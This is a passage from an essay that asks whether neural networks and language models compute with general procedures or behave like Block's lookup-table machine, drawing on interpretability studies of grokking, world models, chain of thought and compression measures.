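The procedure may begin to form even earlier. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes simpler networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that they scored only 0.40%. The researchers extracted the angles from such networks' weights, built idealized networks around them and got 95.8% of the answers right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. However, the original networks couldn't yet add, even if their weights contained the right angles, and the idealized networks succeeded partly because the researchers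 knew which procedure to build.

### What the feed-forward layer does

The formulas require the network to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), but a single neuron can't multiply one input by another. Nanda and colleagues traced part of the multiplication to attention. They also showed that the feed-forward layer outputs the right products, but not how its neurons produce them. Other researchers had described the layer in a related family of networks by running it on every possible input, which amounts to writing out its lookup table.

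*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a better description of that family. Its networks add modulo 59, and the attention block can only average the vectors for the two numbers. If two clock hands of equal length point to 2 and 4, their average points to 3. Averaging therefore gives the angle w(a + b)/2, which is half what the network needs, so the feed-forward layer has to double it.

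Each neuron has a fixed angle φ of its own. It is active in proportion to cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ) when that is positive and is otherwise silent. It then adds to the score of each candidate c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). If there were infinitely many neurons, with their angles spread evenly around the circle, their total would be

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c))

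where the integral runs from −π to π and ReLU is the step that replaces negative values with zero. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. A real layer has only 512 neurons, so it approximates the integral as a student might, by adding up the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, with one rectangle for each neuron.

In the main network Yip and colleagues studied, the rectangles came within 3 to 5% of the true integral. The researchers also calculated a limit on the error from the weights, without trying every input, but that limit was much looser, at 48 to 70%. A useless explanation would give a limit of 100% or more, so theirs explains some of the layer's accuracy, but much of it remains unexplained. Nanda's network can do more with its attention, so it may multiply in a different way.

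### A table could still match the network

The network has no token for 113 and no way to switch to another modulus. A table with 12,769 entries would behave identically and take up about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. Shieber's kind of argument can't rule out such a table, because the network's roughly 227,000 weights could store every entry even at 0.8 bits per weight, the lower of the two measured rates.

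A table is also a finite procedure that gives the right answer for every pair, so the definition of a general algorithm excludes tables only when there is no limit on the inputs. For a finite task, distinguishing an algorithm from a table requires looking at how the system gets from input to output. Here, training never supplied the answers to 70% of the pairs, and the ablations show that the finished network depends on five frequencies that all pairs share.

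### Writing out the steps

A large language model that answers in a single pass through its layers is also limited to a fixed number of steps. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that nearly all known results place such models within a class called TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes this class as families of circuits, one for each input size, whose depth does not grow with the input. Addition is in TC⁰, so the limit does not explain why models get sums wrong. The limit probably rules out some other tasks, such as deciding whether any route connects two points in a large network.

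A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate results, because it can read what it has written and each new token brings another pass through the layers. The survey explains how a transformer could imitate a Turing machine this way. The tokens record the machine's steps so far, and the model uses them to work out the machine's current state and tape contents. With no limit on how much it writes, a transformer can imitate any Turing machine. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) cautions that such proofs show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, not that training will find them.

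In practice, written steps help a great deal with multiplication. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most of the models it tested multiply three-digit numbers correctly more than 90% of the time without writing anything down, but even the leading models can't do this with five-digit numbers. This is partly a problem of learning. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two models trained to multiply four-digit numbers. The one trained in the ordinary way failed, while the other, trained on examples with written steps that the researchers gradually removed, learned to multiply perfectly without them.

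For long sums, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. Most of the mistakes looked like slips in column addition. Either the model had shifted one number a few places against the other, or it had carried when a column came to 9 or failed to carry when it came to 10. These two types made up 63% of GPT-5's errors and 92% of Gemini's. The carrying errors were largely independent of one another. If the chance of a slip is p at each of n such columns, the chance of avoiding them all is

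(1 − p)^n

About a fifth of columns are of this kind, so a 100-digit sum has around 20 of them. An error rate of 1% on each would make 18% of the answers wrong.

Newer models that reason in writing do much better. In October 2026, Mohsenvand gave several of them 20 sums at each of five lengths and allowed them up to 32,768 tokens per answer, including their reasoning. The numbers of correct answers were:

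| Digits in each number | 10 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Sketchpad | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Eight of Gemini's eleven failures at 1,000 digits came from running out of tokens. The comparison with Bie's results doesn't isolate the effect of writing, because the models are also more than a year newer. Writing also doesn't help every model. Without the adaptation, the small model that Mohsenvand adapted for Sketchpad solved 23 of the full set of 220 sums and products when it answered directly, but only 3 when it reasoned first, because it kept running out of tokens.

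The three errors by GPT-6.1 Sol were finished answers that looked just like its correct ones. People who know column addition also make occasional slips, so such errors don't show that a model lacks a general procedure. Correct answers can't fully establish that it has one either, because Mohsenvand proved that when each step may depend on everything written before it, no finite set of tests can guarantee correct answers at every length. Sketchpad avoids this problem only because its network receives one column at a time.

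A model can also write a short program and have a computer run it. Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on long sums when it could do this. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly. The algorithm that adds the digits is then in the human-written software that runs the program. The model still has to recognize that the question calls for addition and write the program, much as a person has to know which buttons to press on a calculator.

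## Generalization as the missing criterion

The missing criterion may be the ability to answer new questions, which lookup tables lack. Yetman quotes a 2009 book by Gallistel and King, who write that tables "only give back what has been already put in." On this proposal, a system that answers new inputs correctly is not a lookup table.

The proposal could be a rule about evidence or an account of what Blockhead lacks. As a rule about evidence, it often works well for a finite network, provided researchers know what the training data contained. The training data for the network that learned to add modulo 113 left out 8,939 of the pairs. A table of the training pairs, with random guesses for the rest, would get about 79 of those 8,939 right, whereas the network got nearly all of them right after grokking.

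The proposal fails as an account of what Blockhead lacks. Block's table is complete, so a judge can type a remark that nobody has ever made before and still get a sensible reply. The objection that the programmers had foreseen the remark doesn't apply to the accidental table in Block's footnote, which had no programmers and no training data. If generalization is correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data, the accidental table generalizes perfectly, yet it is no more intelligent than the programmed one.

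A system can also use a general method without generalizing. Suppose researchers trained the addition network on all 12,769 pairs and it learned the same method with circles. It would add in exactly the same way, but there would be no new pairs for it to answer. Whether a system generalizes, in this sense, depends partly on what it was trained on, while Block's objection to his machine concerns what it does when the judge types something.

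### Copying the nearest example

A right answer to a new question may be weaker evidence than it seems. Against exact lookup, Yetman cites a color experiment from Patel and Pavlick's *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). GPT-3 received a prompt with 63 color codes and their names. Six were the primary and secondary colors, and the other 57 came from one region of the color space, such as shades of red. The model then had to name colors from elsewhere in the space, such as navy blue.

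When the researchers rotated the whole color space, every name got an unfamiliar code, but the model did about as well as before. It did much worse when they assigned the names at random. These results show that it was not just reproducing codes from its training data.

The model could still have been retrieving names from the prompt. The usual code for navy blue is (0, 0, 128), and the code for plain blue, which is in the prompt, is (0, 0, 255). The distance between them is 127, less than the distance from navy blue to any shade of red in the prompt. A program that copies the name of the nearest code would answer "blue", which Patel and Pavlick would score as correct because they accept part of a name. They found that the model did equally well after a rotation and badly after a random reassignment. Copying would produce the same pattern, because a rotation preserves the distances between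 colors.

But copying can't be the whole explanation. Patel and Pavlick report that when they required the exact name, which a program that copies from the prompt could not supply, scores were lower but the trends were the same. They also taught the model some compass directions on small grids, such as north, east and northeast, then tested it on others, such as south and west. Its top three answers included the right one 60% of the time, compared with 61% after a rotation and 9% with random names. Three guesses among eight directions will fairly often include the right one by chance, but a model that only copied from the prompt could not produce a direction that wasn't there.

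Nearest-neighbor retrieval, which copies the answer of the closest stored example, generalizes a little whenever similar inputs have similar answers. If moving a distance d from an input never changes the right answer by more than L × d, for some fixed number L, then copying the answer of an example at distance d gives an error of at most L × d. With enough examples, there is always one nearby, so the error is small.

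The number of stored examples that retrieval needs to handle new inputs depends on how many ways the inputs can vary. If an input consists of n numbers, it takes 10^n evenly spaced examples to ensure that one of them matches any new input to within 5% of the range on each number. That is 1,000 examples for the three numbers in a color code, but 10^20 for inputs with 20 numbers. Some tasks also require an exact answer. A program that answers 36 + 59 by copying the stored answer to 36 + 58 gets 94, which is close but wrong. Success on new sums is therefore much better evidence against retrieval than success on new colors.

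### Taxi routes and detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gives a start and a destination, then lists the direction of travel, such as north or southwest, for each street along the route. They trained one model on shortest routes and another on random walks. They kept the pairs of start and destination used for testing out of the training data.

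Nearly 100% of the models' predicted next moves were legal, and 97% of the complete routes from the shortest-route model were as short as possible. The legal-move score is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks, in which players simply fill the board. A program that picks columns at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

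Finding the shortest route between a new pair of places is more impressive, but a new pair could still lie on a longer training route, and any piece of a shortest route is itself a shortest route. The 2.9 million training routes average nearly 40 moves, so each contains over 700 shorter routes on average. The map has about 21 million possible pairs of intersections, and each pair occurs about 100 times inside the training routes on average, though very unevenly. A program that stored the training routes and could work out which intersections each one passes through could often cut out the piece it needed.

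The researchers then introduced detours. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal move and let the model continue from there. The percentages of routes that stayed legal all the way to the destination were:

| Chance of a detour at each move | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
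| Model trained on random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

With a 1% chance of a detour at each of about 40 moves, roughly a third of the routes contain at least one. The shortest-route model's score fell by 30 points, so a single forced move usually seems to have ruined the route. A program that treated the taxi's current position as a new starting point would still have worked after a detour, but one that needed the whole history to look like a shortest route would have failed, somewhat as Block's machine fails when the whole conversation doesn't match a stored one.

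Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map consistent with each model's routes. Even for the random-walk model, the map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. They concluded that all the models were very far from recovering the actual street map.

### The driver and the map

Yetman doubts that behavior can settle such a question. He imagines Maha driving her usual way home when her partner asks her to pick up the children from school. She gets there, although she has never driven to the school from where she is. The natural explanation is that she has a map, on her phone or in her head, but she could also have tried every possible route, or followed a rule such as "take every right turn" that happens to lead to the school from anywhere in the area. Failing to arrive wouldn't show that she has no map, since the map could contain a mistake, construction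 could block the roads, or she could be distracted. Yetman concludes that no behavior is diagnostic.

The taxi models have since become a real example of a model that fails despite having a good map. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations of the random-walk model. For 99.6% of the intersections they could check, they could tell at least 90% of the time when the taxi was there. They also replaced the model's record of the taxi's position with a different intersection. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that led to the destination from the new position. It never chose that move without the change, and it did so only 8% of the time when they wrote in random intersections.

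The model sometimes makes illegal moves because it loses track of its position. Its codes for thousands of intersections overlap, and on a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens. The code for another intersection can then become stronger, and the model makes a move that would be legal at that intersection. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

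In the shortest-route model, by contrast, the same method could reliably identify only 12.7% of the intersections, and the streets were also much harder to recover. So the earlier verdict was roughly right about the shortest-route model and wrong about the random-walk model, although the maps drawn from both models' routes were messy. The detour test ranked the two models correctly, but it could not show why either failed.

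### Two ways to predict an orbit

Success can hide differences too. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the simulated motions of planets in 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions in solar systems it had never seen almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, under which the force on a planet depends on the two masses and the distance as

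F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the transformer a little further to predict forces, then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When they gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time. They conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned a collection of heuristics, each suited to a particular task.

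This shows that the model's success did not carry over from positions to forces. It doesn't show that the model used a collection of heuristics to predict positions, because a general method for continuing an orbit may not involve force. Long before Newton's law of gravitation, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which is a general rule and not a lookup table.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found signs of both methods in transformers that they trained on a simpler version of the task. When a network could see up to 100 earlier positions, a probe could recover the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, but the forces less well. When it could see only the last two positions, the result was the other way around. The network with the long view made the more accurate predictions, so anyone who judged by accuracy would have picked the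 one that seems to fit curves over the one that seems to compute forces. (These are results from probes, so they don't prove that the networks use the quantities in question.)

Liu and colleagues say that fitting curves amounts to memorizing the training distribution. That seems to understate what Kepler's method can do. An ellipse fits the orbit of any planet around a single sun, including planets nobody has seen, and the method fails only for other kinds of motion. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more ordinary reason why the 2025 model did badly with forces. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens and never fully learned which tokens stand for neighboring places, so it could not work out distances accurately.

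Yetman is right that behavior alone doesn't identify a mechanism, but it can rule one out when we also know something about the system's resources. If Maha reaches the school in ten minutes, she did not try every route in the city. Shieber's calculation similarly rules out a complete lookup table because the table would be too large. Several possible mechanisms usually remain after such exclusions.

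### An open mathematical problem

The best evidence that an answer was not in the training data is that nobody knew it. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if one places n points on a plane. Points in a row, one unit apart, give n − 1 such pairs. Erdős found that a suitable grid does slightly better, with a count of at least

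n^(1 + c/log log n)

for some constant c. The extra part of the exponent shrinks toward zero as n grows. He conjectured that this always happens, so that for any fixed δ greater than zero, the count is below n^(1+δ) once n is large enough.

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements, for infinitely many n, with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ greater than zero. According to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026), this was a general-purpose reasoning model, not one designed for mathematics, and nine mathematicians verified the argument. One of them, Noga Alon, writes in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that most people believed Erdős was right. He thinks every mathematician in the field had thought about the problem.

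The model therefore did not retrieve a stored solution, though it did draw on stored knowledge. Its argument uses class field towers, which mathematicians had developed in algebraic number theory for other purposes. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the tools were not new, although their use on this problem appears to be, and quotes Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI: "The model did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming." Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who contributed to the companion paper, says that AI systems can try all known methods and keep going longer than people without getting overwhelmed.

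A second system gives some idea of how such a search differs from Maha trying every street. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a setup that ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same problem without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the setup used partial results, objections and failed attempts from earlier rounds to choose what to try next. It produced a 22-page draft with the same central idea as OpenAI's solution.

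Even a very fast machine could not have found the proof by trying texts at random, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible texts of only 100 tokens. Something in the model has to make promising steps much more likely than hopeless ones. It could be retrieval of arguments that worked on similar problems, many heuristics about which tools suit which questions, more general reasoning procedures, or all of these together. We can't tell which from the finished proof. Trying known methods on a new problem doesn't count against the model's intelligence, since mathematicians spend much of their time doing that.

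### Unlimited time and memory

Generalization might still explain what Blockhead lacks if we define it without reference to training data. Block's table covers an hour, or whatever period the programmers chose, and a critic could object that a proper test would have no fixed length. Block replies that people have limits too, since few could pass a test lasting 90 years and none could pass one lasting 500.

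But these limits seem to be of different kinds. The linguist Noam Chomsky says that people can understand sentences of any length, and that only things like distraction, boredom, limited memory and death stop them. Without these obstacles, a person could presumably converse sensibly forever, but Block's machine would still reach the end of its table. Perhaps intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without limit, given unlimited memory and time.

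Block accepts that people probably have such an idealized capacity and that his machine doesn't, but he thinks a critic who appeals to it has conceded the argument. To state the idealization, the critic has to say which parts of the system stay the same and which change. The mechanisms that process language stay the same, but their memory becomes unlimited, the person always wants to respond sensibly, and no emotional signals make the person stop. A behaviorist is not entitled to these distinctions, because they are about how the mind works inside.

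Giving Block's machine an unlimited supply of blank tape changes nothing, because the machine has no way of filling the tape with sensible replies. Someone who knows column addition, however, can add longer numbers if we give her more paper. We can predict both results only because we know what each system does with its memory. We could not predict them just from how each behaves within its original limits.

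The critic could try a more modest idealization that removes only death from old age and disease. No person would then have a fixed limit on how long they could converse, but any particular table still would. Block answers that this depends on whether people can erase long-term memories. If they can't, their memories will eventually fill up and they will no longer be able to converse normally. Beings who went senile for this reason after 200 years could still have been intelligent before then. And if human memory holds only 200 years of conversation, a table whose conversations looped back to the start after 1,000 years might do as well as a person forever. A listener with a much better memory would find both the table and people terribly repetitive.

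Block also describes a table that never runs out because its programmers keep lengthening the stored conversations during the test, without seeing what the judge types. One can remove the programmers by supposing that the ever-longer conversations arise by accident. The machine can then reply sensibly indefinitely, only by looking up the next line. A critic can exclude this case by requiring the extra memory to be blank, but that is one more condition on what is inside the system.

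The idealized version concedes Block's main point. It is a form of psychologism, because it distinguishes a table from an algorithm by what their internal steps would do with more room. A behaviorist can't accept this, but someone who already agrees with Block can adopt it as a description of one thing his machine lacks. It isn't a full account of intelligence, because a device that only does column addition could also go on without limit, and it has no thoughts.

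The idealization is also hard to apply to a neural network. Block warned that memory might be so closely tied to language processing that it makes no sense to talk of giving the same mechanisms more memory. In an ordinary transformer, the same kind of weights can store a fact or carry out a step of a calculation, so one cannot enlarge the memory and leave the rest alone. Longer inputs also cause trouble. The random-walk taxi model, for example, never learned what to do with positions beyond the 99th move. The idealization applies most clearly to a model that writes out its steps, because one can let it write more without changing any weights. Whether it would then keep getting the right answers depends on whether its steps pass on everything the later ones need.

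## Compression as the missing criterion

To chat about anything for an hour, Block's machine would need a table too large to fit inside the universe, while a person needs only a brain. This difference in size may be a clue to what the machine lacks. One proposal is that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks without using resources that grow exponentially with the length of the conversation.

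### Averting the explosion

The idea comes from artificial intelligence. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, thought the job of intelligence was to prevent "the exponential explosion of search." A search explodes in this sense when each extra step multiplies the resources it needs. If each step multiplies them by ten, three steps multiply them by a thousand. In Block's tree, each extra remark by the judge multiplies the number of branches by the number of things the judge could type.

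The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised this as an objection in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper at a conference in Cincinnati. According to Block, Dennett would keep the capacity view but require the system to produce sensible replies in a way that avoids exponential explosion.

In his 2007 paper, Shieber points out that what explodes in Block's machine is the storage, not the time it takes to search. He therefore states the condition in terms of storage and calls the result the compact conception. An agent is intelligent if it can respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks without requiring storage exponential in the length of the sequence. A particular agent has a fixed amount of storage, so he also gives an equivalent version that applies to it directly. An agent with S bits of storage must be able to handle conversations at least as long as

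log₂ S

bits. This is a lenient requirement. If a human brain stores about 10^14 bits, the logarithm is about 47 bits, or nine words of English. Anyone who can respond sensibly to whatever a judge might say in nine words is doing more than a table of that size could.

Shieber says that opponents of the Turing test think of intelligence as a bad cold, whose symptoms can be faked without the germ, while its defenders think of it as fluency in Italian, which someone who has just spoken perfectly for an hour can't be faking. The compact conception does require something inside the agent, but Shieber argues that a conversation can reveal it. A random sample of conversations can show that an agent would handle at least half of all possible conversations. A table covering half of them is hardly any easier to store than a full one, because halving a table's size is equivalent to shortening the conversations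 by only one bit. Given how little the universe can store, Shieber concludes that a test of about 140 words would expose a memorizing machine. If he had underestimated the universe's storage by a factor of 10^1,000, the test would need about 800 words.

### Block's dilemma

Block responds that anyone who adds such a condition has accepted psychologism, because the amount of storage or search behind a reply is a fact about internal processing. He is right, so the proposal can't rescue the capacity view. It could still be a good account of what his machine lacks, which he describes only as a certain "richness".

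He also finds the word "avert" ambiguous. It might include postponing the explosion, with methods that can handle an ordinary task but would need impossible resources for a long enough one. Some version of his machine may then count as intelligent. Or the word might mean that a system must avoid the explosion however long the task is. Then people may not count, because human thinking could well rely on methods that work for problems of ordinary size but explode for larger ones.

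Chess shows how this could be true of people. If each position has 30 legal moves, a player who considered all of them would have to examine 900 positions two moves ahead and 810,000 four moves ahead. Good players ignore most moves, but considering only three per position still gives 59,049 lines of play ten moves long. Nobody would conclude that a player who looks ahead this way isn't thinking.

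If postponing is enough, Shieber's figures rule out a complete table in our universe. But whether the table counts as intelligent then depends on how much storage is available. In Block's imaginary world of infinitely divisible matter, the same table would have all the storage it needs and would count as intelligent, even though it would still only be looking up the next line.

Shieber's condition doesn't exclude the chess player, because it limits storage, not search. A player can follow one line of moves, remember whether it was any good, and forget the rest before trying another. But a limit on storage alone also allows a program that runs through every possible reply in alphabetical order and tests each one until it finds one that makes sense. This would take very little memory and an exponential amount of time. Whether the program was intelligent would depend on the test, which would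 have to recognize a sensible reply to anything.

### The length of a description

One can make "compact" precise by counting the bits needed to describe a system or a body of data. A full list of the 12,769 answers for addition modulo 113 takes about 87,000 bits, or 6.8 bits per answer. But a line of code about 50 characters long, or about 400 bits, can print the same list.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million 1s has a very low complexity, since a program can repeat the digit. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because there is no pattern to exploit. No method can compute the exact complexity of every piece of data, but the combined length of a compressed file and the program that unpacks it is an upper limit.

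The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, uses this idea to choose between models. The best model M of some data D is the one with the smallest total

C(M) + H(D | M)

where C(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and H(D | M) is the number still needed to describe the data once one has the model. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, apply this to a lookup table that memorizes the data. The second term falls to zero, but the first becomes as large as the data were to begin with, so the table saves nothing.

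This result is less helpful to the proposal than it seems, because an enormous table can have a much shorter description. Suppose Block's programmers work out every reply from a complete theory of Aunt Bertha. A program containing the theory and an instruction to write out every branch would print the whole tree, so the tree's Kolmogorov complexity is hardly greater than the theory's, even though the tree would not fit in the universe. The same is true of an accidental table with the same entries, because Kolmogorov complexity depends only on the entries and not on how they got there. If compression is what matters, the machine has to actually use the compressed description, and Blockhead uses the full table instead.

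### Choi's ratio

Choi proposes a measure based on what a system stores. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where C(S) is its total description length, including program and data, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. This keeps a system from scoring well by rephrasing a single answer. The size of the number matters less to Choi than what happens as the task grows. A system knows a domain if its output count grows without limit while its description stays the same length.

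| System | Description length | log₂ N | Ratio as the task grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with m entries of b bits | mb | log₂ m | falls toward zero |
| Adder circuit for n-bit numbers | proportional to n | 2n | stays about the same |
| Program that multiplies n-digit numbers | about 800 bits | 6.6n | grows without limit |

For a Blockhead that covers every 100-word conversation in a 10,000-word vocabulary, Choi calculates a density of about 10^-400. The adder's ratio stays constant, so Choi denies that it knows addition.

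Choi holds that language models know their domains. A released model has fixed weights, while the number of different texts it can write keeps growing with their length. Its density is low, as is a human brain's. Choi attributes the low density to breadth and to stored shortcuts, such as a memorized multiplication table, which take up space but save time. Choi limits the claim to tasks where someone can specify what counts as correct, and reserves the word "understanding" for the ability to acquire or change a method.

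If density alone measured intelligence, a person who learned the capitals of fifty countries would become less intelligent, because this adds more to the bottom of the fraction than to the top. Choi avoids that conclusion by looking only at growth, but growth is hard to apply to a network whose task has a fixed size.

### A network that is bigger than its table

The transformer that learned to add modulo 113 has about 227,000 weights. At the usual 32 bits each, they take up 7.3 million bits, about 83 times as much as the 87,000-bit table. Choi's ratio at this size favors the table by the same factor. But raw size can't be the criterion, because the network adds with a general procedure based on angles, while the table only stores answers.

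The network might be more compact than the table on larger tasks. Most of its weights could stay as they are if the modulus were larger, but each additional number needs 128 weights to represent it as an input and another 128 to score it as an answer. The network's size therefore grows linearly with the modulus, while the number of table entries grows with the square of the modulus. If a network of this width could still learn the task, it would become smaller than the table at a modulus of around 1,300.

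Even so, the network does poorly on Choi's test. Its description still grows in proportion to the modulus, while log N grows only with the modulus's logarithm, so the ratio of log N to description length falls toward zero, as it does for a lookup table. The description grows this fast because the network treats every number as a separate symbol and has to store a position on the circle for each. These positions form a small table inside a general procedure, and the test result reflects only the table.

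Size can also mislead in the other direction. A person sitting beside a warehouse of unread tapes doesn't become less intelligent if we count the warehouse as part of the system. Shieber's original wording handles this case because it refers to the storage the agent requires, not all the storage it has. To apply it to a network, we have to find out how much of the content of the weights contributes to the network's answers.

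### Compressing a network

DeMoss and colleagues tried to measure this in transformers of about the same size, which they trained on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. Running an ordinary compression program on the weights was almost useless because the compressed size barely changed during training. The weights are full of random detail left over from their starting values and the training process, and random detail doesn't compress.

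The researchers therefore removed detail before compressing. They rounded the weights to a coarser scale and, where this saved space, replaced large grids of weights with products of smaller ones. They accepted a simplified network only if its loss on the training data stayed within a fixed distance of the original's. They used a search program to look for the amount of simplification that gave the smallest file. Their estimates were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from plain compression.

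With this method, the compressed size rose while the networks memorized the training pairs, then fell as they began to answer new pairs correctly. Networks trained without weight decay or a similar penalty tended to stay complex and never generalized. The number of weights stayed the same, so the changes in compressed size reflect how much of the weights' detail mattered. When the researchers used only rounding, a weaker method, the estimates were about twice as large and the rise and fall disappeared in some of the networks.

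The compressed networks were still not very small. Leaving out some minor terms, a mathematical guarantee that the researchers use has the form

error on new inputs ≤ error in training + √(K / 2n)

where K is the network's complexity in bits and n is the number of training examples. For addition, n was about 2,550, so the guarantee says nothing unless K is below about 5,100 bits. None of the networks got that low. By the same formula, the 400-bit program for printing the answers would have a guaranteed error of less than 30%. The fall in complexity therefore shows that the networks came to depend on less detail, but they remained much clumsier than the rule they had learned.

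A small compressed file would not prove that a system uses a procedure, either. In the addition table, every row is the row above it shifted by one place, and a good compression program could use that pattern to make the table tiny. But a machine that unpacked the table and found its answers there would still be using a lookup table.

### The price of memorizing

Ordinary training doesn't reward a small file, so something else has to explain why a network gives up stored answers for a procedure. The explanation in Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, is based on weight decay, which adds a penalty for large weights. Training then minimizes

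prediction error + (α/2) P²

where P² is the sum of the squares of all the weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Larger weights let a network give the right answer a higher score, which reduces the prediction error but raises the penalty. A circuit is efficient, in their sense, if it produces high scores from small weights.

A network that memorizes has to store another answer for every new training pair, while a general procedure already gives the right answer and needs no extra storage. There should therefore be a critical number of examples above which the procedure takes less storage than memorizing. Grokking happens when the network learns to memorize first, because that is quicker, and then shifts to the procedure that needs less storage.

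To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which they could only memorize, and others on enough real sums that nearly all of their output came from the procedure with angles. Only the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the data grew. The theory also predicts that a network can lose an ability it has learned. The researchers took networks that added perfectly and trained them further on only part of the data. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell to nearly zero, and the size at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay.

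Near the critical size, the two methods should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with clearly middling accuracy on new pairs, such as 83% in one run.

The size of the weights does not measure the number of bits they store, because small weights can still carry a lot of information. Weight decay is also an incomplete explanation, because grokking sometimes occurs without it, and Varma and colleagues suspect that some other effect then favors the circuit that needs smaller weights. Still, the preference for small weights gives a reason to expect that training will not produce anything like Blockhead, since storing all 10^750 paths through an hour's conversation would require an enormous total weight. It also gives a reason to expect some memorization, because when a fact helps with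 only one question, no general procedure can supply it with smaller weights than memorizing it would need.

However, a lookup table can be efficient without being a procedure, as one of the researchers' own simulations illustrates. To check that their ingredients are sufficient for grokking, they built a toy model in which both "circuits" are fixed lookup tables. One contains the right answers to all the questions, and the other only to the training questions. The researchers assigned the complete table a higher efficiency and made it slower to learn. The toy model then grokked, although it contained no procedure for working out an answer.

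### Proofs that are shorter than the table

One can also ask how much work it takes to prove that a system gets its answers right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that a model attends to each number about 3.4 times as strongly as to the number just below it, and then copies what it attends to. They used this to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy.

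The most obvious proof tries all 16.8 million possible inputs, which amounts to writing out the network's lookup table and checking it. Other proofs use facts about the mechanism to cover many inputs at once. For example, if the order of the numbers hardly matters, a proof doesn't have to try every order separately.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
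| Split the network into separate paths and check those | 34 million | 95% |
| Use nearly everything known about the mechanism | 2 million | 70% |

The choice of proof doesn't change how accurate the models are. The guarantee gets weaker because the description of the mechanism leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to allow for the worst way these could combine. When a model's weights fit the description more closely, proofs of the same length give stronger guarantees.

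Proof length can distinguish systems that have similar Kolmogorov complexity. If Block's table came about by accident, any entry could be nonsense, and the only way to establish that all its replies are sensible is to read them all. A proof about a general procedure can cover cases without listing them. On a small task, though, the table is easier to check. Checking the table for addition modulo 113 takes 12,769 comparisons, which is fewer steps than reading the network's weights once. Understanding the procedure becomes an advantage as the task grows. For Gross's models, doubling the range of numbers multiplies the computation needed to try every input by about 32, but the computation needed for the shortest proofs by only about 4.

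*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends such proofs as a test of any account of a network's mechanism, because a more accurate account gives a stronger guarantee and a simpler one gives a shorter proof. But a long proof may mean that the network has no compact mechanism, or just that nobody has found one yet. Gross and colleagues studied only a toy task and could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying.

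### Small systems that don't think

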